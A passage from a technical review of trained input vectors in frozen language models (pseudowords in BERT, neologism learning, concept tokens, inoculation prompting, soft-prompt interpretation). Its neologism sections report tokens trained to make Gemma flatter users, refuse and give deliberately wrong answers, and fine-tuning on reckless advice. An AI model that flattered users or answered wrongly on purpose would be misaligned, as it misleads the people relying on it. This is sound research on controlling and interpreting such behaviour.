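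The exponent varied from token to token, and for many tokens it changed abruptly with the radius. Two of the models, Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B, share a vocabulary but have irregularities around different tokens. Although these results concern only where the real tokens lie, not how a model handles the points between them, they are a reason not to assume that the surroundings of "in" resemble those of "started".

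### Movement in the input space and in the output space

Karidi and colleagues interpret both tests as evidence about the space of BERT's contextual representations. But they moved the input vector and observed the predictions at the blank, without reporting how far the focus token's contextual representation moved.

Input vectors that are far apart can produce almost the same output. The ordinary vector for "in" and its pseudoword do so while the cue is visible, but they lead to different predictions once the cue is masked. Separate regions of the input space therefore need not correspond to separate regions of the output space, and the correspondence also depends on the sentence.

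A straight line of inputs generally becomes a curve of outputs, and equal steps along the line need not produce equal steps along the curve. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured this effect in models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families. They took the vectors at the last position of two texts after the first layer, $A$ and $B$, and gave the later layers a point on the line between them. If $F$ is the output of the remaining layers for the first text, they calculated

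$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A+\alpha(B-A))\rVert$$

at 50 values of $\alpha$. For texts with very different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "in", the output hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. For similar texts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it moved at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues divided each curve by its final value, so the curves show the shape of the change but not its size.

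The researchers repeated the measurement with 1,000 pairs of unrelated texts. The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, while models with random weights gave nearly straight curves. They saw similar behaviour in several other model families, including GPT and Llama, but not in Gemma. Their vectors had already passed through one layer, whereas pseudowords are input vectors, so the match is not exact.

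One could easily make the same measurement for pseudowords in BERT by masking the cue, recording the output at "in" for each $\mathbf{z}_\alpha$, and plotting its distance from the output for $\mathbf{z}^*_1$. If the output jumped at the same $\alpha$ at which the predictions switched from cities to months, that would be direct evidence of a border in the space of contextual representations. If the output moved steadily while the predictions switched, the border would arise from the way BERT turns its vectors into words at the blank.

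## Fitting one vector to several contexts

A pseudoword that represents the purpose sense of "for" should work in other sentences about purposes. Karidi and colleagues tested this by moving pseudowords into new sentences. They fitted one to "for" in "The book is for reading", then used it in place of "for" in "The cup is for ___". BERT should have predicted a word like "drinking", but it still predicted "reading". They give no count, but report that in most cases the prediction either stayed the same or became incoherent.

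A likely explanation is that the vector contains information about the cue, as some of the masked predictions already suggested. Karidi and colleagues similarly propose that the pseudoword overfits its original context. Layer normalisation can make a pseudoword behave differently at another position, but it is a less likely explanation here because "for" is the fourth word in both sentences, which differ only in "book" and "cup".

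A single vector can hold that much information. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) put one trainable vector in front of a text and adjusted it until a frozen model could predict the text token by token. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens, with at least 99% accuracy. With Pythia-160M, whose vectors have 768 components like BERT's, the limit was 80 tokens for text from books and 65 for randomly chosen words. The sentence "The book is for reading." has only six tokens. However, they trained these vectors to store a text, whereas a pseudoword search only tries to match one contextual representation, so the result shows that overfitting is possible but not that it happens.

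### Averaging the vectors or averaging the loss

Karidi and colleagues tried two ways to get a vector that works in more than one sentence. Both start from $n$ sentences that use the focus token in the same sense $\eta$.

Post hoc averaging fits a separate pseudoword $\mathbf{z}^*_i$ to each sentence and takes the mean:

$$\bar{\mathbf{z}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{z}^*_i$$

The other method fits a single vector to all the sentences at once by minimising the average loss:

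$$\mathbf{z}^*_\eta = \underset{\mathbf{z}\in\mathbb{R}^{768}}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \mathrm{BERT}_i(\mathbf{z}) - \mathbf{x}_t^{(i)}\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathrm{BERT}_i(\mathbf{z})$ is the output at the focus token when $\mathbf{z}$ replaces that token's input vector in sentence $i$, and $\mathbf{x}_t^{(i)}$ is the target from that sentence. The subscript on BERT, which the paper omits, indicates that each term uses a different sentence.

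The team tested six senses: "about" with a topic, "for" with a purpose, "had" as an auxiliary, "had" with food, "with" for a feeling, and "with" for a companion. They mention five ambiguous words in their text but list only these four. Each sense had 23 sentences, 14 for fitting and 9 for testing, so there were 54 test sentences.

| Input vector | Correct sense, top 1 | Correct sense, top 5 |
|---|---|---|
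| Ordinary vector | 31.5% | 31.9% |
| Average of 14 pseudowords | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Joint loss | 57.4% | 53.7% |

The top-1 figures correspond to 17, 6 and 31 sentences out of 54. With the joint loss, the model gets 14 more sentences right than with the ordinary vector, a fairly large improvement. But the experiment tests only six joint vectors, one for each sense, and the paper doesn't report their results separately. If two senses had gone from two correct sentences to all nine, they would account for the whole gain.

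To tell whether averaging made the individual pseudowords worse or whether they were already this bad, we would also need to know how often a pseudoword from a single sentence gives the right sense in these 54 sentences.

It is also unclear what counts as a correct answer. A vector for "had" with food could produce a food merely by carrying over "pizza" from a training sentence. Sentences like "The cup is for ___" are a better test because the cue from the training sentence no longer fits.

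### Why averaging might do worse than the ordinary vector

Karidi and colleagues don't explain why averaging did so badly, so the explanations below are hypotheses. The simplest is that the average of several solutions need not be a solution. The equation $x^2=1$ has the solutions 1 and −1, but their average, 0, is not a solution. If the 14 searches end in separate parts of the input space, the mean of the vectors they find may lie in a region where BERT's predictions make no sense.

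The mean may also be far from every pseudoword. Suppose the 14 pseudowords have equal length and are at right angles to each other, as independent random vectors nearly are. The cosine similarity between the mean and each of them is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{14}}\approx 0.27$$

That is a cosine distance of 0.73. In the perturbation test, vectors at roughly that distance gave the right sense only about a third of the time, even in the original sentence. The averages did worse, scoring close to the most distant vectors in that test. The sentences differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. Pseudowords for the same sense may also be more similar to each other than random vectors are, in which case the mean would be closer to all of them.

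Averaging also shortens the vector. In the example with right angles, the mean is 27% as long as the pseudowords. BERT adds a position vector of fixed length to the input vector before it normalises, so the position vector would have almost four times as much weight relative to the mean as it had relative to each pseudoword during the fit.

Information about the cues seems a less convincing explanation. If the pseudowords differed only in whether they contained "reading", "eating" or "cutting", their average should suggest purposes in general and therefore do better than the ordinary vector.

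One could narrow this down by putting the average back into the 14 training sentences and measuring its distance from each target. A large distance would show that the average already fails in those sentences, while a small one would mean that the problem is the move to new sentences. Starting all 14 searches from the same vector would also help, because the results could then not be far apart just because of different starting points.

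### What the joint loss favours

The ordinary vector for "for" fits all 14 sentences perfectly, so its joint loss is zero. Fitting 14 sentences instead of one gives about 14 times as many equations for the same 768 unknowns, so the only other exact solutions are probably copies of the ordinary vector with a constant added to every component. A search that reached zero loss would therefore probably return the ordinary vector or one of these copies, and score 31.5%. The joint vectors scored 57.4%, so the searches presumably got stuck or stopped before reaching zero loss.

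The toy model in which the input vector supplies $v$ and the cue supplies $wc$ shows how this could help. Let the cue's contribution be a vector $\mathbf{c}_i$ that differs between sentences. The target is $\mathbf{c}_i$, the output is $\mathbf{v}+w\mathbf{c}_i$, and the joint loss is

$$L(\mathbf{v},w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \mathbf{v}-(1-w)\,\mathbf{c}_i\rVert^2$$

For any fixed $w$, the best $\mathbf{v}$ is $(1-w)\bar{\mathbf{c}}$, where $\bar{\mathbf{c}}$ is the average of the $\mathbf{c}_i$. The remaining loss is $(1-w)^2$ times the variance of the $\mathbf{c}_i$.

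With one sentence, the variance is zero, so every $w$ gives a perfect fit, and unless $w=1$, the vector $\mathbf{v}$ contains all the details of that cue. With several sentences, $\mathbf{v}$ contains only what the cues have in common, as a sense vector should. But the remaining loss also pushes $w$ towards 1, where $\mathbf{v}$ is zero and no longer represents the sense.

In an example with two cues, (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), the first number stands for purpose in general and the second for a particular purpose. Starting from zero, gradient descent quickly gets close to $\mathbf{v}=(0.5, 0)$ and $w=0.56$. It then drifts towards $\mathbf{v}=(0,0)$ and $w=1$, and the remaining error shrinks about 18 times more slowly than in the first phase. If the search stops between the two phases, $\mathbf{v}$ represents purpose in general but no particular purpose.

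If BERT behaves similarly, the accuracy on the test sentences should rise during the fit and then fall.

Both methods also need more supervision than the original one, as Karidi and colleagues point out, because someone has to choose the sentences that share a sense. The result therefore shows that one vector can serve a group of uses that people chose, but it is weaker evidence that BERT groups those uses in the same way.

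A useful control would be to fit one vector for "with" to a mixture of sentences, some where it introduces a feeling and some where it introduces a companion. If this vector did as well on the test sentences as the two separate vectors, grouping by sense would not matter. To give the ordinary vector the same information, one could put a few training sentences in front of the test sentence as plain text.

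### One-token approximation

A method that predates the BERT experiments also fits one vector to several contexts, but for words that BERT splits into fragments. In *Rare Words*, Schick and Schütze (2020) found that BERT often fails to understand uncommon words. For "A lime is a ___" its top predictions are "lime", "lemon" and "fruit", but for "A kumquat is a ___" they are "noun", "horse" and "dog". Schick and Schütze wanted to train a second model that infers a word's vector from its spelling and sentences that contain it. As training examples, they needed one vector for each of many words, including words with no row of their own in BERT's embedding table.

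They called their solution one-token approximation. It searches for the vector that affects the surrounding words in the same way as the fragments do:

$$\mathrm{OTA}(w)=\underset{\mathbf{v}\in\mathbb{R}^{768}}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{c\in C}\ \sum_{l}\ \sum_{i\in c}\lVert \mathbf{h}_i^{l}(c,\text{fragments of }w)-\mathbf{h}_i^{l}(c,\mathbf{v})\rVert^2$$

Here $C$ is a set of contexts, $l$ runs over all the layers of BERT, and $i$ runs over the tokens around the word. BERT computes the vector $\mathbf{h}_i^l$ for token $i$ at layer $l$. The sum excludes the word's own position.

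In one-token approximation, a vector is scored only by its effect on the neighbouring tokens. A pseudoword fit matches only the output at the focus token, so its vector can score well even if it affects its neighbours in the wrong way. One-token approximation seems closer to what the masked predictions measure, because a pseudoword can influence the blank only through other tokens' attention to it.

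The search can't return the original input, and an exact match is usually impossible. When one token replaces three, the words after it move two places to the left and get different position vectors.

Schick and Schütze compared two kinds of context. The fixed context contains only the word and a full stop, between the two markers that BERT always receives. The random contexts also have one randomly chosen word on each side. They expected random contexts to work better, because a word's meaning is often easier to see from its interaction with other words. Random contexts are mostly meaningless, but this may help, because no particular cue appears in all of them and the vector is therefore unlikely to encode one.

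They then tested the vectors on sentences like the one about the kumquat, measuring how highly BERT ranked the correct answers. One-token approximation did much better than using the first fragment's vector, the last fragment's vector or the average of all of them. It was only slightly worse than leaving the fragments in place. It also improved the second model, whose score rose from 0.219 to 0.258 compared with training only on words that already had a single token. (The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the best correct answer.)

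Dobler and colleagues' token distillation is a modern version of the idea. It uses real text instead of random words and usually matches only the last layer's hidden states. On medical questions, eight models averaged 66.5% with the original fragments and 64.6% with the distilled vectors. Averaging the fragments' vectors gave 60.8%. Training the new vector to predict the next word on the same snippets gave 63.0%, so matching hidden states worked a little better than learning from the text alone.

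### A recovery test with known answers

Schick and Schütze chose their settings by testing the method on words that already had a vector. They picked 1,000 single-token words at random from BERT's vocabulary, fitted a new vector to each as if it had none, and measured the cosine distance between the fitted vector and the real one.

Each search started from a vector of zeros and used the Adam optimiser with an initial learning rate of 0.001. (In one place they describe the starting vectors as random.) They tried between 100 and 5,000 steps. After the first few iterations, random contexts always gave a smaller average distance than the fixed context, and the difference between the two methods' best results was statistically significant. With random contexts, the distance was smallest after 4,000 steps, so they used this setting for words without a known vector.

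The BERT team could have used a similar test for pseudowords. It doesn't require anyone to judge BERT's predictions, and it can be used to decide practical questions, such as which layer to match, how many sentences to use and when to stop.

Starting from zero also helps here, because a vector that kept its random starting values in the flat directions would be far from the correct vector even if it worked perfectly. Comparing the two vectors' effects in new sentences would avoid this problem, so it would be a good addition to measuring the distance between them.

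However, the test needs a change before it can validate sense vectors. The known answer for "in" is its ordinary vector, so recovering it would mean the search had failed to isolate a sense. Words with a single sense avoid this problem but test only the optimiser. To check the sense itself, one could use a word with a near-synonym that has only the relevant meaning. For example, "about" in "The clip is about a minute" means much the same as "roughly". A good pseudoword for this sense should lead to predictions similar to those for "roughly", in this sentence and in others.

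### New words in frozen models

Linguists have used a related method to study whether models have abstract grammatical categories. They add a new word to a model, train only its vector on a few sentences, and test the word in other kinds of sentences. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (Studdiford and Misra, 2026) traces the idea to neural network research of the 1990s. The same approach led to the neologisms in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which are new words trained on preferences between a model's answers.

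Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, based their experiment on studies of infants. Someone who hears "I saw a blick" can tell that "blick" is a noun and go on to say "The blick jumped". Kim and Smolensky gave a larger version of BERT two new words and one sentence for each, such as "A ___ needs two people" for a noun and "She ___ at the group" for a verb. They compared the two words' probabilities at blanks in 200 other sentences. BERT gave the right word the higher probability in 88% of cases for nouns and verbs, but in only 67% for nouns and adverbs, where guessing would give 50%. Training took an average of 51 passes over the two sentences.

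Kim and Smolensky pointed out that such a vector might succeed by resembling one noun. They suggested checking whether a region of vectors works equally well. Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars?*, did this by reducing the vectors to two dimensions and plotting the new words alongside 500 known members of each category. During training, new nouns moved towards the known nouns and new adjectives towards the known adjectives. Misra and Kim then picked random points from these regions, converted them back into full vectors and tested them without training. Accuracy was between 70% and 93%, depending on the pair of categories.

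Two coordinates are enough to make a vector behave roughly like a noun or an adjective. Pseudowords differ because averaging them does not work and nothing keeps the search near the vocabulary. One could add a penalty for moving far from the embeddings of real prepositions.

Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, trained three BERT-type models on 12 sentences containing two new nouns, one for a substance that someone sprays or loads and one for the place where it goes. After training on sentences like "I sprayed the THAX onto the door", the models had to choose the right noun in 78 kinds of sentence, including passives and questions. They were correct in 81% to 89% of cases. The models generalised by treating the new nouns like words already in their vocabulary. The vector for the substance had become more similar to those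 of words for substances, and the vector for the place more similar to those of words for countable things.

A new verb with an arbitrary set of suitable subjects and objects was much harder to learn. When Wilson and colleagues trained only the verb's vector, the models failed even on the training sentences, and the team had to train all the weights instead. The failure might mean that a single vector can't give a word a pattern of use that no existing word has, or it might be a result of masking. In the later runs, the team masked the verb as well as the nouns during training. If they also did this in the failed runs, the verb's vector never entered the model, so it could not have influenced the model's choice of nouns.

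Most of the tests above measure the new word's score at a blank, whereas a pseudoword has to work as an input. BERT uses the same vector for both roles, but how well the vector works can differ between them, which affects how much these studies can tell us about pseudowords. In *One-shot and few-shot learning of word embeddings* (2017), Lampinen and McClelland used a model with separate vectors for the two roles and found that learning a new word improved the model's predictions of that word more than its predictions of the surrounding words.

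Studdiford and Misra's experiment does test the vector as an input. They used two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images and text, and trained only the vectors of a singular noun and its plural. In one condition, the captions were the same for both nouns, as in "Look at the ___", and only the pictures showed whether there was one creature or several. The models then had to choose between "jumps" and "jump" after each noun. They did better than chance, even with up to three nouns of the opposite number before the verb, but worse than with real nouns.

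The new vectors again moved towards real nouns of the same number. Studdiford and Misra measured this along the line from the average plural noun to the average singular noun. In the smaller model, singular nouns learned from pictures moved 0.164 towards the singular end, and plural ones moved 0.118 towards the plural end. Nouns learned from text moved about half as far. The researchers had also used real nouns alone to find internal directions that control the choice of verb form. Changing the model's internal vectors along these directions generally shifted the choice for the new nouns too, so the model processed them at least partly like real ones.

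Even with a frozen model, the training sentence affects how well a new word generalises. In *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024), Misra and Kim taught small models a new verb from a single sentence with a short introduction, such as "Jenny pilked it to a boy with blue pants". They then tested the verb in the other order, as in "I pilked you a present", and repeated this with thousands of training sentences that differed in features such as phrase length and pronoun use. How well the verb generalised to the new order depended on whether the training sentence put the more prominent participant first. Similar differences could affect pseudowords, so the choice of the 14 sentences may matter as well as their number.

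A vector for a new plural noun has the advantage that it can move towards thousands of existing plural nouns, whereas few English words have only the temporal sense of "in". "During" is perhaps the closest, and it would be interesting to see whether a joint vector for temporal "in" moves towards it.

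## Vectors trained on a model's answers, and how to put them into words

In neologism learning, researchers add a new token to a chat model, put it in a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", and adjust its input vector until the model's answers show a chosen behaviour, such as flattery. They train the vector on text, as in the experiments with new nouns and verbs, but here the text consists of answers to requests. A pseudoword search instead adjusts the vector to match a stored contextual representation.

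The simplest loss for this purpose is

$$L(\mathbf{e}) = -\sum_{t}\log p\big(y_t \mid x(\mathbf{e}),\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $x(\mathbf{e})$ is the request with $\mathbf{e}$ as the new token's input vector, and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of an example answer. As before, the model stays frozen.

Unlike the pseudoword objective, this loss favours an existing word's vector only if the word already produces the behaviour, so a low loss is direct evidence that the vector has the intended effect. But because the loss depends only on the text, two vectors that lead to the same answers score equally well even if the model processes them differently. This kind of training therefore provides less information about the model's internal representations.

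### Neologism learning

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open chat model from Google. They took 700 questions from a public collection and had a stronger model answer them under an extra instruction, such as to be as concise as possible or to flatter the user. Three samples per question gave 2,100 training instances for each behaviour. Each training request consisted of the question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the gap and the extra instruction left out. The new vector started as a copy of the vector for "accurate" or "single".

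Each instance also includes a rejected answer, which shows how Gemma responds by default. The loss has two parts. The first falls when the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was before training. This could happen even if both answers became less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability fell more. The second part prevents this because it falls only when the chosen answer becomes more probable.

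Hewitt and colleagues then tested each neologism on 100 new questions. They report how much of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training answers it closed:

$$\frac{\text{score with the neologism} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{training score} - \text{ordinary score}}$$

| Behaviour | Ordinary answers | Training answers | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% |
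| Short answers | 787 words | 90 words | 105% |
| One sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% |
| Flattery | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% |
| Refusal | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 | 95% |
| Wrong answers | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% |

The average across the seven behaviours is 92%. Long answers are the only clear failure, and the other six average 101%. With the simple likelihood loss, the overall average fell to 70%, and the figure for "like" fell from 103% to 30%.

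On five of the behaviours, putting ten examples in Gemma's prompt, with no training, closed 46% of the gap, while the neologisms closed about 100%. The comparison favours the neologisms because they were trained on 2,100 examples. The result also depends on the model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is much stronger, closed 86% of the gap with the ten examples.

A plain English instruction is a more demanding comparison. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two neologisms on Mistral 7B, one for answers under 50 words and one for answers suited to schoolchildren. The neologism for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, about as much as the English instruction that had produced its training answers (94.8%). The one for schoolchildren closed 69.2%, less than the 85.7% its instruction closed.

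When Park and colleagues put both neologisms in one request, the figures fell to 84.5% and 23.4%. The neologisms did better than LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that here trained 3.4 million numbers instead of 4,096. But they used the same settings for both methods, and the fine-tuned model often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, so better settings might have reversed the result.

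A trained vector should be most useful for behaviours that are hard to describe. Hewitt and colleagues tested one such behaviour, writing answers that are more probable under Gemini, a stronger model, than a reference answer. They trained a neologism for this together with one for shorter answers and one for answers with more numbers. The neologism for probable answers succeeded in 67% of cases, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. But 63% of its answers were also short, so the vector may mainly represent brevity.

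Hewitt and colleagues argue that it had not, because only 4% of the answers were short when they asked for answers that were both probable and numerical. In those answers, though, the success rate for probability fell to 24%, which suggests that much of the original success came from shortening the answers. The rate was still higher than the 11% for examples in the prompt.

### The length of the trained vector

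Some of the trained vectors became unusually long, and Hewitt and colleagues were concerned about how the model would treat them in other requests. They added a penalty to the loss:

$$0.1\,\max(\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert - 1,\, 0)$$

This is zero up to a length of 1 and then grows in proportion to the excess. They used it in a larger training run, with ten wordings of the request and six negated ones, such as "Give me a not ___ answer".

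The average score across a range of test requests was 77% with the original training, 86% with more wordings, and 89% with more wordings and the penalty. But when a request contained two neologisms, the penalty lowered the score from 76% to 54%. A vector that works well alone may therefore combine badly with others, even at a normal length.

The researchers don't explain why the vectors grow. In models that carry the raw input vector forward from layer to layer, a longer vector makes the layers' additions at that position relatively smaller, so it might keep its influence through more of the model. This is only a guess. Rescaling a trained vector and measuring the model's behaviour at each length could test it.

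### Training on definitions

A vector can also be trained without examples of the behaviour. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a vector on definitions of a concept, replacing every mention of its name with the new token. They kept the model, Llama 3.1 8B, frozen and minimised the ordinary next-word loss. As with the joint loss for pseudowords, the aim is a vector that represents what the contexts have in common.

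Their first concept was hallucination, the tendency of language models to give false answers that sound plausible. GPT-5 wrote 20 paragraphs about it, with 102 mentions. The researchers then asked Llama 1,000 factual questions, with a system prompt that told it either to generate the concept or not to generate it:

| System prompt | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% |
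| "Do not generate" + concept token | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% |
| "Generate" + concept token | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% |
| "Do not generate hallucinations" | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% |

The token works in the expected direction, but mostly by making the model decline to answer. Of the questions it did answer, the model got 45% right with the negated token and 47% right without any instruction. The ordinary word "hallucinations" had about the same effect as the token, so this experiment doesn't show that training added much.

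The second concept, recasting, gives better evidence. Recasting is a way of teaching languages in which the teacher repeats a pupil's sentence in correct form without pointing out the mistake. Sastre and Rosá used 306 answers by Uruguayan schoolchildren, 215 of which contained errors. With the token, Llama recast 62% of the faulty answers, compared with 23% without an instruction. With the word "recasting" instead, it recast only 17%, because it usually corrected the mistake explicitly.

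Putting all the definitions in the prompt raised the rate to 94%, but Llama then also "corrected" 90% of the answers that had no errors, compared with 54% with the token. It asked the required follow-up question in only 63% of cases, compared with 98% with the token. The token had a weaker effect than the full definitions but interfered less with the rest of the task.

Such a vector stores new facts poorly. Sastre and Rosá trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on an invented article about an "Austral Tower" in Montevideo. The model answered questions about the Eiffel Tower correctly with the first token. With the second, it wrote about a famous tower in Uruguay but made up names, dates and heights.

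Kuratov and colleagues trained vectors that could store long texts, but each vector had to reproduce only one text from its beginning, whereas a concept token has to help predict many passages in which it appears at different places. The training also helps the model use what it already knows about the Eiffel Tower, but the model has no prior knowledge of the Austral Tower.

### Where trained vectors lie

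Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, compared trained vectors with the vocabulary in three much larger models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B. They wanted to stop harmful behaviour from spreading when a developer fine-tunes a model on data that includes harmful examples, such as reckless advice about extreme sports. A known remedy, inoculation prompting, puts an instruction to give reckless advice before every harmful example, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction and shows it less in other situations. But any user can type the instruction, so Africa and Holmes replaced it with a trained token, which they deleted before deployment.

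They first trained the token on the frozen model, starting from the vector for "thing". Most of the training consisted of questions about pairs of answers, such as which one had more of the token's property. They penalised vectors longer than the median vocabulary vector, a limit that suits each model better than a fixed length of 1.

The trained vectors did not lie in a remote part of the input space. On Gemma, they were farther from their nearest vocabulary token than 66% to 78% of ordinary tokens are from theirs. On Qwen, this figure varied from 19% to 97% between tasks. On OLMo, the vectors stayed close to the vector for "thing", with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.80.

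After training the token, Africa and Holmes fine-tuned the model itself on the reckless advice, with the token as the whole system prompt. They then compared the model's internal state under the token with its states under about 1,040 prompts that a user could type. They measured the distance from the token's state to the nearest typed prompt's state, and divided it by the typical distance between neighbouring typed prompts' states.

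| Model | Ratio before fine-tuning | Ratio after fine-tuning | 95% of typed prompts are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.5 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Gemma | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| OLMo | 1.3 | 22.4 | 2.1 |

OLMo has the trained vector closest to an ordinary word and by far the most isolated internal state. Typing "thing" did not bring back the reckless advice, although its vector is similar to the trained one. The separation on OLMo therefore comes from the fine-tuned model and can't be inferred from the vector.

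Training the vector still mattered. When Africa and Holmes skipped this step and used an exact copy of "thing", the same fine-tuning left the token's state very close to that of the typed word, with a ratio of 0.2. Training seems to have made the vector just different enough for fine-tuning to treat it separately.

The trained token had little effect on the frozen models' behaviour. The English instruction multiplied the odds of a reckless answer over a safe one by at least 55. The trained token multiplied them by about 2 to 5 on Qwen and had no effect on Gemma. It had an effect on OLMo, but so did every other one-word system prompt.

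### Looking up the nearest token

The most obvious way to put a trained vector into words is to find the vocabulary token closest to it. Researchers have often tried this with soft prompts, which are sequences of trained vectors placed before a task's input. The result is usually a string of unrelated words.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that even a readable result can be meaningless. They tried to train soft prompts that performed a task well while their nearest tokens spelled out a text that had nothing to do with it. To do this they added a second term to the task loss:

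$$L_{\text{task}}(\mathbf{p}_1,\dots,\mathbf{p}_n) + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{e}_i\rVert^2$$

The $\mathbf{p}_i$ are the trained vectors and the $\mathbf{e}_i$ are the input vectors of the chosen text. The number $\gamma$, usually 0.01, controls how strongly the second term pulls the prompt towards the text.

The experiments tested a 774-million-weight version of GPT-2 on five classification tasks. They used 62 irrelevant texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. For each text, an unconstrained prompt of the same length was also trained. The overlap in the table measures how many words the looked-up text shares with the chosen one.

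| Task | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, tied to irrelevant text | Relative loss | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes (SST-2) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes (SST-5) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer required (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

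In four of the five tasks, the overlap was at least 94% and the loss of accuracy was at most 2%. TREC was the exception, perhaps because good prompts for it are harder to find. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89% accuracy, although its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another prompt classified film reviews, although its nearest tokens formed a line of computer code.

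Tying the prompts to texts that correctly described the task lowered accuracy by about 1.6% on average, compared with about 1.4% for the irrelevant texts.

The explanation that Khashabi and colleagues give is geometric. Nearest-token lookup divides the input space into regions, one for each token, and every vector in a region gets the same name. With the dot product as the measure of closeness, which they used, the region of token $w$ is

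$$\{\mathbf{z} : \mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{e}_w > \mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{e}_v \ \text{ for every other token } v\}$$

Suppose a model has only two tokens, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Lookup then gives the first token for every vector whose first component is larger, including (0.51, 0.49) and (5, −3). Each token's region contains infinitely many vectors, and the many layers that follow can turn small differences between them into large differences in the output. In line with this, the loss of accuracy on SST-2 fell with model size, from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

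The experiment shows that misleading prompts exist if someone deliberately searches for them. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

It also may not apply to a single vector, because the effect was much weaker for short prompts. The overlap was nearly complete with 14 or more tokens, but below 60% with four tokens when the prompt still performed the task. This is probably because a small shift in each of only four vectors isn't enough for the task, so some of them have to leave their regions. A weaker pull towards the text can't be the reason, because the second term divides by $n$, which means each vector in a four-token prompt is pulled more strongly than one in a 14-token prompt.

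If that trend continues, a lone pseudoword or neologism would have even less freedom to work from a position near an arbitrary word. But the word nearest to it still might not describe it correctly. The single-token OLMo vectors have "thing" as their nearest token, yet with the sports vector in place the frozen model could usually identify which answers contained reckless advice.

### Asking the model

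Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model what the new token means, a method they call self-verbalisation. When they asked Gemma about the neologism for wrong answers, it generated the explanation that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", even though the training examples contain only answers that show the behaviour and no descriptions of it.

A model can easily make up a meaning for a neologism, so the description it gives needs a test. Hewitt and colleagues use what they call plug-in evaluation: they replace the neologism in the request with the description and measure how much of the gap the model still closes.

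They tested two kinds of description. For the first, they asked Gemma for synonyms of the neologism and tried each one in "Give me a ___ answer". For the second, they asked Gemma twelve questions about the neologism and had Gemini 2.5 Flash condense the replies into one instruction.

| Behaviour | Gap closed by the instruction | Gap closed by the best synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 39% | 24% | voluminous |
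| Short answers | 110% | 58% | identical |
| One sentence | 98% | 86% | statement |
| Frequent use of "like" | 32% | 5% | single |
| Flattery | 100% | 33% | unparalleled |
| Refusal | 76% | 44% | nonfunctional |
| Wrong answers | 127% | 24% | tiny |

The instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, close to the neologisms' 92%. For long answers, the instruction did about as well as the neologism (39% and 36%), so the model may be the limit there rather than the vector.

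However, a high score does not guarantee a correct description. The instruction for wrong answers scored 127%, more than the training answers. It told the model to reply with random words or strings of characters and to avoid complete sentences. Such answers are wrong, but the training answers contained factual errors, not random text. The test measures one property of the answers, and very different texts can have that property.

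Some of the information may also come from Gemma's behaviour rather than its descriptions. The questions included the phrase "Give me a ___ answer", so the neologism affected the style of the replies that Gemini was given. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", where Gemini could have used how often the word occurred.

A further doubt is that the synonyms often resemble the word whose vector the training started from. The vector for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". The vector for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The synonyms may reflect what was left of the starting vector. Asking Gemma the same questions about an untrained copy of that vector could test this.

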